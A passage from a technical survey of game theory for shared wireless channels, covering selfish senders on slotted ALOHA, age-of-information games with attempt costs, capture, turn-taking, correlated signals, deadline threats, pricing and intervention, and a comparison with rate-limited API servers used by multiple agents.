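This happens because each sender's probability has to keep the others indifferent. Sender 3 now has more to gain from a success, so it is indifferent only if senders 1 and 2 are more likely to interfere. Sender 2's odds of transmitting rise from 0.50 to 1.00. Sender 1's age hasn't changed, so the odds of senders 2 and 3 must still add up to 1.01, and sender 3's odds fall to almost zero. With only two senders, each sender's probability depends on the other's age, not its own.

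This is a doubtful prediction of how real senders would behave. Sender 3 is indifferent, so it has no reason to choose 0.005 over transmitting in every slot. Every sender also has to know the others' ages exactly. The pattern soon breaks down too, because once sender 3's age passes about 4.01 message lengths, its formula gives a negative probability and no equilibrium exists in which all three randomize.

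The same game also has an equilibrium in which sender 3 transmits and the others wait. The ages are then 3, 4 and 1, compared with 1, 4 and 5 if the freshest sender transmits. An engineer would want this equilibrium, but nothing in the game selects it.

*A Markov Game of Age of Information From Strategic Sources* (2023) models selfish sources that see the current age of information at every step. It finds an equilibrium that translates into smooth threshold policies, which tie updating to that age. Designers of cooperative systems also use thresholds, keeping a sender silent while its information is fresh. In *Self-Adaptive Threshold ALOHA* (2026), senders adapt using one bit of feedback about the channel. If one setting of the rule is at least as large as the number of senders, they take turns without collisions after a finite time. This result assumes that every sender follows the rule,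 so it doesn't show that selfish senders would also take turns.

In the mixed equilibrium, senders all become more likely to transmit as their information ages together. With ten senders of equal age, and collisions again twice as long as successes, each sender transmits with probability 0.10 at an age of 2 message lengths, and a message gets through in 39 percent of slots. At an age of 5, the probability is 0.31 and successes fall to 11 percent of slots. At 10, the probability is 0.50 and only 1 percent of slots carry a message. Ten senders taking perfect turns would have an average age of about 5.5, so even ages normal for a well-run channel are high enough to cause heavy collisions.

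### Freshness seekers and throughput seekers on one channel

Senders that want fresh information may have to share a channel with senders that want throughput. For instance, the US communications regulator let Wi-Fi use a band reserved for cars that broadcast their positions. Gopal, Kaul and colleagues (2019), in *Coexistence of Age and Throughput Optimizing Networks*, model this as a contest between two networks, each a single player that picks one transmission probability for all its devices.

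Whatever the other network does, the throughput network does best when each of its devices transmits with the usual probability for a cooperating group, which is one divided by the number of devices in that network.

The age network's choice depends on how long a collision lasts. In one example, each network has five devices, a collision lasts a tenth as long as a successful transmission, and the age network starts with an age of 1.01. If the age network stays silent, its expected age at the end of the slot is 1.45, mainly because the other network delivers a long message in 41 percent of slots. If all five of its devices transmit at once, no message from either network gets through, and the age rises only to 1.11.

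So every device in the age network transmits in each of the first 36 slots, which in effect jams the channel. By the 37th slot, the network's average age has passed a threshold of 4.55, and each device transmits with probability 0.93. These payoffs also count age at the end of each slot, so they favor short slots, as the payoffs in the one-slot game do.

When collisions last at least as long as successful transmissions, the age network often stays silent until its information is old enough to justify transmitting, which benefits the throughput network. With two throughput devices and collisions twice as long as successes, increasing the age network from two devices to ten raised the throughput network's payoff from 0.204 to 0.245, because the additional age devices interfered with one another and so transmitted less.

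An earlier paper with the same main title, by Gopal, Kaul and Chaturvedi (2019), reports that a throughput network does better when it shares the channel with an age network than with another throughput network. This fits the case where collisions are long. When they are short, however, the age network in the example above blocks 36 slots in a row, whereas five more throughput devices would leave about a third of the slots free.

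The length of a collision also affects whether the networks prefer to cooperate. In the 2019 model by Gopal, Roy and colleagues, the networks can cooperate by letting a coin toss assign each slot to one of them. With short collisions, the throughput network generally prefers the coin toss and the age network is more inclined to compete. With longer collisions, these preferences reverse. Both networks accept the coin toss over a reasonable range of settings only if the networks are small.

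### A cost for each attempt

In Badia's letter, all slots have the same length, and each sender chooses one transmission probability for the long run. If A transmits with probability *t* and the others all stay silent with probability *Q*, A succeeds in a fraction *tQ* of slots. Its average age is then

1/(*tQ*) − 1,

where the letter counts age as 0 in a slot with a success. The quantity *tQ* is A's throughput, so for a sender of this kind, minimizing age and maximizing throughput are the same thing. If attempts are free, always transmitting is again the dominant strategy.

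The two goals lead to different choices when each attempt has a cost *c*. A sender that wants freshness then minimizes 1/(*tQ*) − 1 + *ct*. For a given *Q*, its best choice is *t* = 1/√(*cQ*), capped at 1. As the channel gets busier, *Q* falls and A transmits *more*. With *c* = 8 and one other sender, A's best reply is to transmit with probability 0.40 when the other's probability is 0.2, and 0.91 when it is 0.85.

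A sender that wants throughput does the opposite, and stops transmitting when *Q* falls below *c*. Its throughput can't fall below zero, so it loses little by giving up on a crowded channel. Average age has no upper limit, so one more success is worth a lot to a sender that wants low age and rarely succeeds.

If all *N* senders use the same probability, a milder equilibrium than everyone always transmitting requires

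*t*²(1 − *t*)^(*N*−1) = 1/*c*.

The left-hand side is largest when *t* = 2/(*N* + 1). If 1/*c* is above that maximum, the equation has no solution. Solutions therefore exist only if *c* is at least

(*N* + 1)^(*N*+1) / (4(*N* − 1)^(*N*−1)).

This threshold is 6.75 for two senders, 184 for ten and about 18,500 for a hundred. For a large number of senders *N*, it is close to 1.85*N*². A milder equilibrium appears suddenly when the cost reaches the threshold, whereas in the throughput game any increase in cost makes senders a little less aggressive.

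At any such equilibrium, a sender's average spending per slot, *ct*, equals its average age plus 1. With ten senders and a cost of 184 per attempt, each transmits in 18 percent of slots and has an average age of about 32 slots, so its spending is as bad for it as having information about 33 slots old. Few senders will naturally have such a high cost, but Badia notes that *c* could also be a charge added to stop senders from transmitting constantly.

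For two senders and *c* = 8, the milder equilibrium is *t* = 0.5. Each sender has an average age of 3 and an average transmission cost of 4 per slot, for a total of 7. If the two cooperated to minimize this total, each would transmit with probability 0.314, and the total would be about 6.15. The selfish senders have fresher information than the cooperating ones, whose average age is 3.64, but their extra transmission cost outweighs that benefit. The price of stability here is about 1.14, and it approaches 1 as *c* rises.

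The joint optimum solves 1 − *Nt* − *ct*²(1 − *t*)^*N* = 0. In the letter, the cost term has a plus sign, which would put the solution above 1/*N* and contradict the letter's statement that it lies below.

The analysis contains a second mistake. Above the threshold, the equilibrium equation has two solutions between 0 and 1, and both are equilibria. Badia dismisses the larger one as the point where a sender does worst, but when the other senders' probabilities are held fixed, the sender's total cost has only one turning point, which is its minimum. For two senders and *c* = 8, the larger solution is *t* = 0.809, with a total cost of 11.9.

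This equilibrium is unstable. If both senders start at 0.80 and repeatedly switch to their best replies, they gradually fall to 0.5. If they start at 0.82, they move to 0.83, 0.87 and 0.97, and then transmit in every slot. The larger solution separates the starting points that lead to recovery from those that lead to collapse, as the bad equilibrium does for Menache and Shimkin's senders with fixed demands.

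All senders transmitting in every slot remains an equilibrium whatever the transmission cost, so Badia finds an infinite price of anarchy. This result depends on averaging over an endless future. If B always transmits, A's average age is infinite whatever A does, and saving 8 per slot doesn't make an infinite total smaller. Over any finite period, A's age would rise just as much if A waited, but A would save the cost of its attempts, so a sender with a deadline or a battery would have a reason to stop.

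Real senders can also vary their timing instead of using one fixed probability. *Strategic Backoff of Slotted ALOHA for Minimal Age of Information* (Buratto, Munari and Badia, 2025) compares reactive and proactive backoff schemes. A proactive scheme works best for keeping the average age of information low when senders decide for themselves. A centrally imposed reactive scheme suits systems that need to keep age within a limit.

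### A price of anarchy close to 1

Saurav and Vaze (2020), in *Game of Ages*, also study senders who care about age and pay for each attempt, but they find a price of anarchy that approaches 1 as the number of senders grows. They start from a learning rule. Time is divided into long blocks of slots, and a sender uses one transmission probability throughout a block. At the end of the block, it moves that probability part of the way towards

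e^(−ρ₁*C*) − e^(−ρ₂)/(1 + Δ),

where *C* is its average spending on attempts during the block, Δ is its average age, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are settings it chooses for itself. High spending makes it transmit less, and a high age makes it transmit more. The probability never falls below a fixed minimum. A sender doesn't need to know how many others there are.

Saurav and Vaze prove that, with suitable settings, senders who follow this rule settle at a single set of probabilities. They then construct a payoff function for which those probabilities are a Nash equilibrium. They call it a virtual utility, because the senders never calculate it. If *p* is a sender's transmission probability and α = *c*ρ₁, the function is, apart from a constant,

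−e^(−α*p*)/α − (*p*²/2)(1 + *Q*e^(−ρ₂)).

The price of anarchy of 1 is calculated from this virtual utility function. The other senders affect it only through *Q*, which shrinks towards zero as the group grows. In a large group, a sender's virtual utility therefore hardly depends on what the others do, so the senders would gain almost nothing by cooperating. When the others transmit more, the function rises slightly because *Q* gets smaller, even though the sender's messages collide more often. Saurav and Vaze incorrectly describe it as falling.

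Age itself gets much worse, growing exponentially with the number of senders in their simulations. With the minimum probability of 0.05 used in one simulation, their conditions lead senders in a large group to transmit with a probability of about 0.4 or more, regardless of the group's size. For ten senders, this means an average age of at least about 240 slots, compared with about 25 if each transmitted with probability 0.1 and about 5 if they took turns.

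So the two papers' results don't conflict on how well selfish senders keep their information fresh. Badia's senders minimize age plus cost and may choose any transmission probability, including 1. Saurav and Vaze's senders follow a rule that keeps this probability below 1, which rules out the collision trap. Saurav and Vaze show that senders can reach a stable point with very little information, but the price of anarchy doesn't measure how fresh the senders' information is at that point.

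### Freshness with capture

Capture, which lets a receiver decode a message despite a collision, reduces the cost per attempt needed to restrain senders. Badia, Zanella and Zorzi add capture to the game with a cost per attempt in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Age of Information for Slotted ALOHA Access* and the longer *A Game of Ages for Slotted ALOHA With Capture*. In their model, the receiver decodes a signal if it is stronger than *b* times the combined strength of all the others. A smaller *b* means a better receiver, and if *b* is below 1, the receiver may decode several messages from the same collision.

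If signal strengths follow an exponential distribution, as is typical of radio echoes, a message survives a collision among *j* senders with probability 1/(1 + *b*)^(*j*−1). When all *N* senders always transmit, each has an average age of (1 + *b*)^(*N*−1) − 1. This age is now finite, so a high enough cost can make a sender prefer to hold back. Always transmitting is no longer an equilibrium when *c* exceeds (1 + *b*)^(*N*−1).

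| Senders | *b* | Average age if all always transmit | Milder equilibrium appears above *c* = | All-transmit equilibrium disappears above *c* = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 10 | no capture | infinite | 184 | never |
| 100 | 0.02 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 69 million | 513 | 69 million |
| 100 | no capture | infinite | about 18,500 | never |

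Badia and colleagues call capture strong if *b*(*N* − 1) is less than 2. When capture is strong, the milder equilibrium replaces the bad one at a single value of the cost. The only case of weak capture in the table is 100 senders with *b* = 0.2, where a cost of 513 creates a milder equilibrium but the bad one persists at any realistic cost.

With strong capture, selfish senders also come close to the joint optimum, because an extra attempt does little harm to others. In Badia and colleagues' calculations for senders spread over a circle around the receiver, the selfish and optimal probabilities are practically identical for 10 and 50 senders. When obstacles unpredictably weaken the signals of 40 senders, the two probabilities are close at *b* = 0.05 but clearly different at *b* = 0.2.

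### Senders who report the same thing

In the games so far, each sender benefits only from its own updates. But two sensors in the same room may measure the same temperature, so the receiver needs a reading from only one of them. *Static and Repeated Cooperative Games for the Optimization of the AoI* (Catania, Buratto and Perin, 2025) models two such sensors, each with a limited number of transmissions left. If both transmit at once, the receiver still gets a fresh reading, but one transmission is wasted.

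A sensor's best reply to a transmission is now always silence, because it gets the benefit without the cost. If the other sensor is silent, it transmits only when the receiver's information is older than a threshold,

θ = *c* + α ln((*G* + 1)/*G*),

where *G* is the number of transmissions it has left and α is the weight it puts on saving them. With *c* = 2 and α = 3, a sensor with ten transmissions left acts once the age passes 2.3, and a sensor with only one left waits until 4.1.

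When the age δ is above both sensors' thresholds, one may transmit while the other stays silent, or both may randomize. If the sensors are identical and both randomize, each transmits with probability 1 − θ/δ, where θ is their shared threshold. (The paper's printed formula can give values above 1, but its indifference equation leads to this one.) If the threshold is 4 and the age is 8, each transmits half the time, and in a quarter of slots neither does because each leaves it to the other.

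Catania and colleagues simulate repeated play and find that the average age is close to that of a central schedule for most settings. Munari and Badia (2024) study any number of equivalent sources over a limited period and find a price of anarchy above 1.5 even for a few sources, rising as more join. Catania and colleagues simulate particular equilibria rather than the worst one, so the two results aren't directly comparable. *Intrinsic Price of Anarchy of Age of Information for Converging Sources* (Badia, 2025) examines the same conflict between a shared interest in freshness and costs that each source bears alone.

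### When freshness changes the throughput result

For senders with separate updates and no capture, the answer depends on how much an attempt reduces the sender's payoff and how long a collision lasts. The table compares the outcomes over a single slot or with fixed probabilities, and measures throughput per slot.

| | Senders want throughput | Senders want freshness |
|---|---|---|
| Free attempts, collisions as long as successes | One sender holds the channel, or nothing gets through | The same |
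| Free attempts, shorter collisions | The same | Nothing gets through at any equilibrium |
| Free attempts, longer collisions | The same | No trap for two senders; for three or more, the trap is one of several equilibria |
| Costly attempts, equal slots | Any positive cost removes the trap | The trap remains, and a milder equilibrium needs a cost above about 1.85*N*² in large groups |

Wanting fresh information therefore helps most when a failed attempt takes longer than another sender's successful one. It makes matters worse when failures are quick, or when senders care so much about staleness that the penalty for an attempt hardly deters them.

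## Theory: repetition, shared signals and prices

A selfish sender waits only if it benefits from waiting, which it seldom does in a single slot with free attempts. Theorists have studied four possible incentives to wait: gains in later slots, a common signal that assigns turns, a threat that takes effect at a deadline, and an operator who charges for attempts.

### Taking turns in a repeated game

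Tyagi, Gopal and colleagues (2023), in *Spectrum Sharing For Information Freshness*, repeat the one-slot freshness game infinitely many times with the same senders. Each sender adds up its age at the end of every slot, giving later slots less weight. If the discount factor is α, an age of 4 counts as 4α one slot later and 4α² two slots later. A sender with α = 0 counts only the current slot, and one with α close to 1 is very patient.

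Tyagi and colleagues look for subgame perfect equilibria, in which no sender gains by changing its own plan at any slot, whatever the current ages and past actions. This excludes threats that nobody would want to carry out when the time came. To test a plan, it is enough to check that no sender gains by breaking it once and then returning to it.

The two rules tested are access-fair and age-fair. Under the access-fair rule, a random draw that everyone can see picks one sender for each slot, with equal probability. Under the age-fair rule, the sender with the oldest information transmits, so the senders soon settle into a fixed rotation.

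When collisions last at least as long as successes, both rules are equilibria for any number of senders and any α. A sender can break either rule in only two ways, and neither helps it. If it skips its own turn, its information gets older instead of being renewed. If it transmits during someone else's turn, its information ages by the length of a collision, which is at least as long as a success. Under the age-fair rule, transmitting out of turn also delays the sender's own turn, because the sender it blocked is still first in line.

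This result holds even for α = 0, so it doesn't depend on patience, and neither rule includes a punishment. When collisions are longer than successes, a slot with exactly one transmitter is already an equilibrium of the one-slot game, and the rules only choose the transmitter.

Tyagi and colleagues conclude that neither rule is an equilibrium when collisions are shorter than successes. This is correct for the access-fair rule, because a sender that collides cuts another sender's message short and reaches the next draw sooner, with the same chance of winning it as before.

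For the age-fair rule, however, their proof compares ages only at the end of one slot and ignores the delay to the offender's own turn. If two senders are alternating, one gains by causing a collision only if the collision lasts less than 1/(1 + α)² times as long as a success. This threshold is 44 percent when α = 0.5 and 25 percent for extremely patient senders. Alternating can therefore remain stable when collisions are slightly shorter than successes, but not when they are a tenth as long, as in Tyagi and colleagues' simulations.

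A third proposed rule, for short collisions, compensates the senders who wait. If a successful transmission lasts σ_S and a collision lasts σ_C, each sender except the one with the oldest information gets the slot with probability (σ_S − σ_C)/Δ, where Δ is the age of its information. The sender with the oldest information gets the remaining probability. With σ_S = 1.01, σ_C = 0.101 and Δ = 3, the formula gives a probability of about 30 percent, just enough to make following the rule as good as colliding within that slot. When ages are low, the rule leaves some slots idle.

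Tyagi and colleagues simulated this rule for two to six senders and discount factors from 0.1 to 0.99. In their introduction, they report that it is an equilibrium for a large range of discount factors, but only when there are few senders. In the simulation section, they write that it is not an equilibrium for discount factors up to 0.99, even with few senders. These statements conflict, so the simulations give the rule little support.

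None of the three rules punishes a deviation later, as strategies in repeated games usually do. Two senders could alternate and, after any collision, both transmit in every slot forever. This threat is credible when collisions are short, because both transmitting is then an equilibrium of each slot taken alone. With collisions a tenth as long as successes, the threat deters both senders from deviating if α is at least 0.82. However, a single accidental collision also triggers the punishment, after which no transmission succeeds.

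A milder punishment, such as the temporary jamming among Wi-Fi cheaters, has to target the right sender. Canzian and colleagues exclude repeated games from their designs because senders would have to remember what they observed, detect deviations and coordinate the punishment.

### A common signal

The access-fair rule works only if all senders see the same draw. Robert Aumann described the general idea, called correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A signal gives each player a recommended action, and no player gains by departing from it as long as the others follow their recommendations.

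A coin toss before every slot can coordinate the two senders in the earlier example, who each lose 0.2 per attempt. On heads A transmits and B waits, and on tails they swap. Both outcomes are equilibria, so neither sender gains by ignoring the coin. Each earns 0.4 per slot on average, and every slot carries a message. In the mixed equilibrium, each earns 0 on average, and only about a third of slots carry a message.

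If attempts are free, the coin still gives an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because the sender who should wait loses nothing by transmitting.

The coin toss also requires someone to decide which sender is heads. Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, show that agents can work this out for themselves from a signal with no built-in meaning, such as a clock or the decimals of a stock price. The signal takes one of *K* values in each slot. Every agent keeps a table that lists, for each value, whether to transmit or stay silent. With one channel, the agents learn as follows:

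- At the start, every agent's table has it transmit at every value.
- After a collision, each agent involved changes its entry for the current value to silence with probability *p*.
- An agent that stays silent listens, and if the channel is idle, it changes its entry for that value back to transmitting.
- After a success, or after hearing a busy channel, an agent changes nothing.

With ten agents and *p* = 1/2, all ten collide the first time a value comes up, and about five of them drop out. The number still transmitting falls by about half each time that value returns. If the last few drop out together, the next slot with that value is idle and all ten start again. If exactly one is left, it succeeds, the others hear a busy channel, and that agent keeps the value from then on.

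Cigler and Faltings prove that, for one signal value, this process reduces the number of agents transmitting to one or zero within about (log *N*)/*p* steps, where *N* is the total number of agents. The chance of reaching one before zero is more than 1 − *p*, so the expected time to settle grows only with the logarithm of *N*. More signal values take longer because the agents have to settle each one separately. In simulations, the time grew roughly in proportion to *K*.

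More signal values also make the result fairer, because each agent has an equal chance of winning the channel for each value. Cigler and Faltings measure fairness with Jain's index, which is 1 when everyone gets the same amount. For one channel, the index equals *K*/(*K* + *N* − 1), where *K* is the number of signal values and *N* is the number of agents. With ten agents, it is 0.1 for one value, 0.53 for ten values and above 0.9 for more than 81. Cigler and Faltings also ran two general-purpose learning algorithms without a signal. These eliminated collisions too, but one agent then held the channel permanently.

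The scheme's throughput drops only when agents misread the signal about 10 percent of the time or misjudge what happened on the channel about 1 percent of the time. It is more sensitive to turnover, where an agent loses its table and starts again. With 32 agents and 32 signal values, a chance of about one in a thousand per slot of this happening is enough to reduce throughput to about 37 percent, the same as random access.

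Newcomers also make the shares of throughput unequal. In one test, a quarter of the agents started together and the rest joined one by one. The last quarter to join got about 4.5 times the first quarter's throughput when newcomers began by transmitting at every value, but about a fifth of it when they began cautiously.

Cigler and Faltings report that Wang and colleagues implemented the scheme in a real wireless network in 2011, using the transmitted data itself as the signal. Throughput was two to three times that of slotted ALOHA. The experiment shows that the learning rule is practical, but because these devices followed the rule, it doesn't show whether selfish devices would adopt it.

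An agent that never drops out wins the channel for every signal value, because the others eventually give up. Cigler and Faltings call this the "bully" strategy and exclude it by assuming that agents are willing to cooperate. They suggest a cost for using the channel as the remedy. The cost lowers the bully's payoff while others are still competing, but the bully still has an incentive to outlast them, because an unchallenged sender earns 1 − *c* in every slot.

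*Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (2015) presents a more general learning rule, based on a common random signal, that leads agents to an efficient coarse correlated equilibrium most of the time. "Coarse" means that no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore the signal, though an agent might still gain by disobeying the signal after seeing it.

### Deadlines and the threat of a blocked channel

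Punishment does little to deter a sender with only one message, because it can transmit in every slot until the message gets through and then leave. Fiat, Mansour and Nadav studied such senders in 2007, and Nadav presents the results in a thesis. All *n* senders start together with one packet each, and each wants to succeed as soon as possible, however many attempts it takes. They all hear whether each slot was idle, a success or a collision, so they know how many senders remain.

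Because senders leave after a success, a sender can now gain by letting a rival go first. If A transmits in every slot, B does best to wait one slot and then use the empty channel. Two senders therefore can't get stuck in a collision trap, though three or more still can.

Another equilibrium has no trap, and each sender's probability of transmitting depends only on the number of senders remaining, *k*. To find it, Nadav considers a sender that transmits in every slot until it succeeds. If the others each transmit with probability *q*, this takes 1/(1 − *q*)^(*k*−1) slots on average. At equilibrium, the sender must be indifferent between doing this and following the same rule as the others. This condition determines *q* for each *k* in turn, starting from *k* = 2. The equilibrium *q* is close to √2/(√*k* + 1), which is much higher than the cooperative 1/*k* when the group is large.

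With ten senders, each transmits with probability 0.34 at first and needs about 43 slots on average to get through, compared with about 14 if they cooperated. With a hundred senders, the average wait is hundreds of thousands of slots, because letting one rival get through gives a sender too little benefit to justify waiting when many others remain.

The outcome changes if each message has a deadline, after which it is worthless, and delay before then does no harm. Nadav proves that if there are at least 15 slots per sender, an equilibrium exists in which all senders almost certainly succeed in time. If there are only about two slots per sender, everyone transmits nearly all the time and almost certainly nobody succeeds. In a numerical example with 20 senders and a deadline at slot 100, the probability of transmitting stays near 1/20 until about 70 slots before the deadline, then climbs quickly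 to 1.

The original senders have no deadline, so the protocol creates one. If the game starts with *n* senders and three or more remain at slot 100*n*, they all transmit in every slot for the next e^(9*n*) slots, which jams the channel. With ten senders, the jam would begin at slot 1,000 and last about 10³⁹ slots. To avoid it, senders behave almost as they would before a real deadline, and there is only a tiny probability that they don't all finish in time. The average delay may still be huge, because the wait in that rare case is so long.

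The threat is formally credible because the blockade is itself a collision trap, in which no sender gains by being the only one to stop transmitting. Nadav therefore describes the protocol as subgame perfect. But the senders carry out the threat only because they are indifferent between transmitting and stopping, and even a small cost per attempt gives each of them a reason to stop. Christodoulou, Ligett and Pyrga note in *Contention Resolution under Selfishness* that the protocol "completely collapses under non-zero transmission costs".

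The blockade has other weak points. The senders would all be better off if they agreed to end it, and subgame perfection only guarantees that no sender gains by changing its plan alone. A receiver with capture could decode a message despite a collision, so the senders could not block the channel. A sender that arrived late would also suffer for a delay it didn't cause.

Senders may also know less than the protocol requires. Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Contention Resolution with Limited Feedback*, study senders that learn only whether their own attempts succeed. For two senders, they find an equilibrium in which each transmits with probability 2/3 in the first slot and after every collision, and always transmits after staying silent for a slot. A sender needs three slots on average, compared with about 2.6 when both can hear the channel.

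The same authors prove that, even with two senders, two common types of protocol cannot be equilibria if their expected finishing time is finite. One type fixes the transmission probability for each slot in advance. The other is backoff, as in Ethernet, where the probability depends only on how many times the sender has failed. For more than two senders, they give a protocol that again relies on a deadline. Everyone very probably finishes in a time proportional to *n*, but the expected time is infinite.

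Christodoulou, Ligett and Pyrga give efficient protocols for the case where each attempt lowers the sender's payoff. But these protocols are approximate equilibria, so a sender may gain slightly by deviating, and in every slot each sender must learn how many others attempted. *Strategic Contention Resolution in Multiple Channels* (Christodoulou and Melissourgos, 2018) extends the problem to several channels, where the protocols that finish in the best possible time again have infinite expected delay.

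### Prices and intervention

If an operator charges for attempts, senders can do without threats against each other. Canzian and colleagues design such a charge for senders whose payoff is a weight θ times the logarithm of their throughput. A sender that pays *c* times its transmission probability does best to transmit with probability θ/*c*, whatever the others do, as long as they leave it some chance of success.

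The best price equals the sum of all senders' weights. For ten senders with a weight of 1 each, the price is 10, each sender transmits with probability 0.1, and total throughput matches that of a cooperating group. Each sender also pays 1, which Canzian and colleagues count as a loss.

Their alternative, called intervention, requires no payments. A device monitors the channel and destroys some of the acknowledgements meant for any sender that transmits too often. Suppose the target transmission probability is 0.1 and the device destroys a share of acknowledgements equal to ten times the excess. A sender that transmits with probability 0.15 loses half of its acknowledgements, so it does worse than at 0.1, and a sender that transmits with probability 0.2 loses all of them.

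Transmitting at the target rate is now the weakly dominant strategy, and if everyone does it, the device never has to act. The collision trap is still an equilibrium, but selfish senders no longer have a reason to move toward it.

Both designs require the operator to tell senders apart, estimate how often each one transmits, for example by counting its successful messages over a period, and know how much each one values throughput. To charge a price, the operator must also know how senders weigh money against throughput and have a secure way to collect payments.

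Measurement errors affect pricing and intervention differently. Overcharges and undercharges roughly cancel out over time, but nothing makes up for an acknowledgement that the device destroys by mistake. Canzian and colleagues consider the case where estimates may be off by up to 0.1 in either direction and everyone knows this. Intervention then works perfectly for up to five senders. In larger groups, the simple rule they analyse leads each sender to transmit with probability 0.2, whatever the group's size. With fifteen senders, that delivers 0.13 messages per slot instead of a possible 0.38. Pricing works better with more than fifteen.

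An operator can also reward successful transmissions. Hansen, Münster and colleagues calculate such rewards in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective for Efficient Modern Random Access* (2024) for devices that send several copies of each packet. The receiver uses the copies it can read to resolve some collisions. Throughput was up to 34 percent higher than when each device sent one copy.

With two devices and no noise, a very large reward works well because either both packets get through or neither does, so the same outcome is best for both devices. In the basic collision game, a large reward does harm because it far outweighs what a sender loses by making an attempt, which pushes selfish senders back towards the trap.

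### What each device needs

An engineer can check the following conditions in any system where senders share a limited resource.

| Device | Conditions | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking without punishment | Attempting out of turn doesn't help the sender that does it | Have one sender break its turn once, and compare its later results with those of an obedient sender |
| Punishment in later slots | Senders are patient, stay long enough to suffer, and can detect a deviation; targeted punishment also requires identification | Compare the gain from one deviation with the loss during the rest of a typical stay, and see whether a sender can return under a new identity |
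| Common signal | All senders read the same value at the same time, and those told to wait have a reason to obey | Log the value that each sender reads, and measure what a sender gains by ignoring it |
| Threat of blocking | Attempts are free, at least three senders remain, and overload destroys every message | Exceed capacity on purpose and count the messages that still get through |
| Price | The charge covers failed attempts and falls on whoever decides to send | Make an attempt that fails, and see whose bill or budget changes |
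| Intervention | The operator can attribute every attempt, and its error is at most half the target rate | Compare the operator's estimates with the senders' own logs |

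## A rate-limited server compared with a collision channel

A receiver on a basic collision channel loses all ten messages if ten arrive in one slot. A server that gets ten requests when it has room for one normally serves one and refuses nine. How much of the channel theory applies to an API therefore depends on how the server treats requests above its capacity. Five questions bring out the differences:

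- Does excess demand destroy every request, or only the excess?
- Does a failed attempt cost the client anything?
- Does an attempt delay or cancel a rival's success?
- Can the server tell clients apart?
- What can a client observe before it asks?

On the basic collision channel, if two or more senders transmit at once, all their transmissions fail, so one sender's attempt can make a rival's transmission fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. A failed attempt wastes at most the power for one transmission. The receiver treats all senders alike, and a sender can at most listen for a transmission already under way.

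### Ten agents and one request per slot

Suppose ten agents each want fresh answers from a server that can serve one request per slot. An agent's age is 0 in a slot where it succeeds and rises by 1 in every other slot. If all ten ask in every slot and the server picks one at random, each has a 0.1 chance of success in each slot, and its average age is 1/0.1 − 1 = 9. If they take strict turns, each agent's age runs from 0 to 9 and averages 4.5.

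If ten senders on a slotted ALOHA channel each transmit with the best probability, 0.1, each succeeds in 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.0387 of slots.

| Arrangement | Successes per slot | Average age, in slots |
|---|---|---|
| Server, agents take turns | 1 | 4.5 |
| Server, all ask and one succeeds at random | 1 | 9 |
| ALOHA, all transmit with probability 0.1 | 0.39 | 24.8 |
| ALOHA, all transmit in every slot | 0 | grows without limit |

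Agents that never hold back requests to the server get fresher information than senders that cooperate as well as they can on the ALOHA channel.

The incentive to attempt is stronger at the server than on the channel, where a sender gains nothing by transmitting when everyone else does. At the server, an agent that sends a request when everyone else does still has a one in ten chance of an answer, so if attempts are free, it does strictly better by asking, whatever the others do.

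This incentive remains when each attempt has a small cost, whereas any positive cost removes the trap on the channel. If a served request is worth 1 and each attempt costs *c*, all ten agents ask in every slot when *c* is below 0.1 and randomize when it is above 0.1. If each asks with probability *t*, an attempt succeeds with probability (1 − (1 − *t*)¹⁰)/(10*t*), which must equal *c* at the symmetric equilibrium. With *c* = 0.2, each agent asks in about half of all slots, and the server is busy in 99.9 percent of them. Ten selfish senders on the channel with the same cost get a message through in 33 percent of slots.

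The agents still waste attempts. They make about five per slot at 0.2 each, which uses up the full value of the one request served and leaves them a net payoff of zero. If they took turns, they would make one attempt per slot and together keep 0.8.

An attempt at this server can take a rival's place, but the server still completes one request, like a radio receiver with capture. The group loses regular service instead. With random selection, about 4 percent of the time an agent has gone at least 30 slots without an answer, while an agent in a rotation never waits more than ten slots.

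### Five ways to limit requests

A token bucket lets clients save up permits for a burst. If the bucket holds up to 60 permits and gains one per second, a client that has been quiet for a minute can send 60 requests at once, and after that one per second. When agents share a bucket, the first to ask after a permit appears gets it. If nine agents each ask once a second at random moments and a tenth asks ten times a second, the tenth gets about 53 percent of the permits.

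A fixed window counts requests and resets the count to zero at set times. With a limit of 60 per minute, clients can send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* describes a one-hour window that allows an ordinary user 5,000 requests. Ten agents that each send one request per second on that user's behalf would use up the allowance in a little over eight minutes, then be refused for the rest of the hour.

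A sliding window prevents the double burst by counting the requests made in the 60 seconds up to the present moment. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes one inside a program that sits between agents and an API. The program records the time of each request, and once the count reaches the limit, a new request waits until the oldest one drops out of the window.

A concurrency cap limits the number of requests in progress. GitHub's cap of 100 permits 50 requests per second if each takes two seconds, but only five per second if each takes 20 seconds. A long request holds up rivals, as a long message does on a CSMA/CA channel.

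A queue holds excess requests until the server can process them, usually in order of arrival. An agent in the queue keeps its place and doesn't have to resend its request.

| | Excess requests | Cost of failure to the client | Effect on rivals | Telling clients apart | What a client can see first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token bucket | Server refuses them | None, unless refusals count | Takes a permit until the next refill | One bucket per account or other label | Permits left and refill time, if the server reports them |
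| Fixed window | Server refuses them until the reset | None, unless a block follows | Uses part of the allowance until the reset | One count per label | Requests left and reset time |
| Sliding window | Server refuses them until older requests drop out | None, unless refusals count | Fills a place for one whole window | One count per label | Requests left |
| Concurrency cap | Server refuses or holds them | None, unless a ban follows | Fills a place until the request finishes | One count per label | Often nothing |
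| Queue | They wait, until the queue is full | Waiting time | Delays everyone behind it | Server can take clients in turn if requests carry a label | Queue length, if the server reports it |

All five give an agent a reason to send requests, because an agent that never asks gets nothing. In these plain forms, none reproduces the collision trap, because the server keeps working at its full rate however many agents ask.

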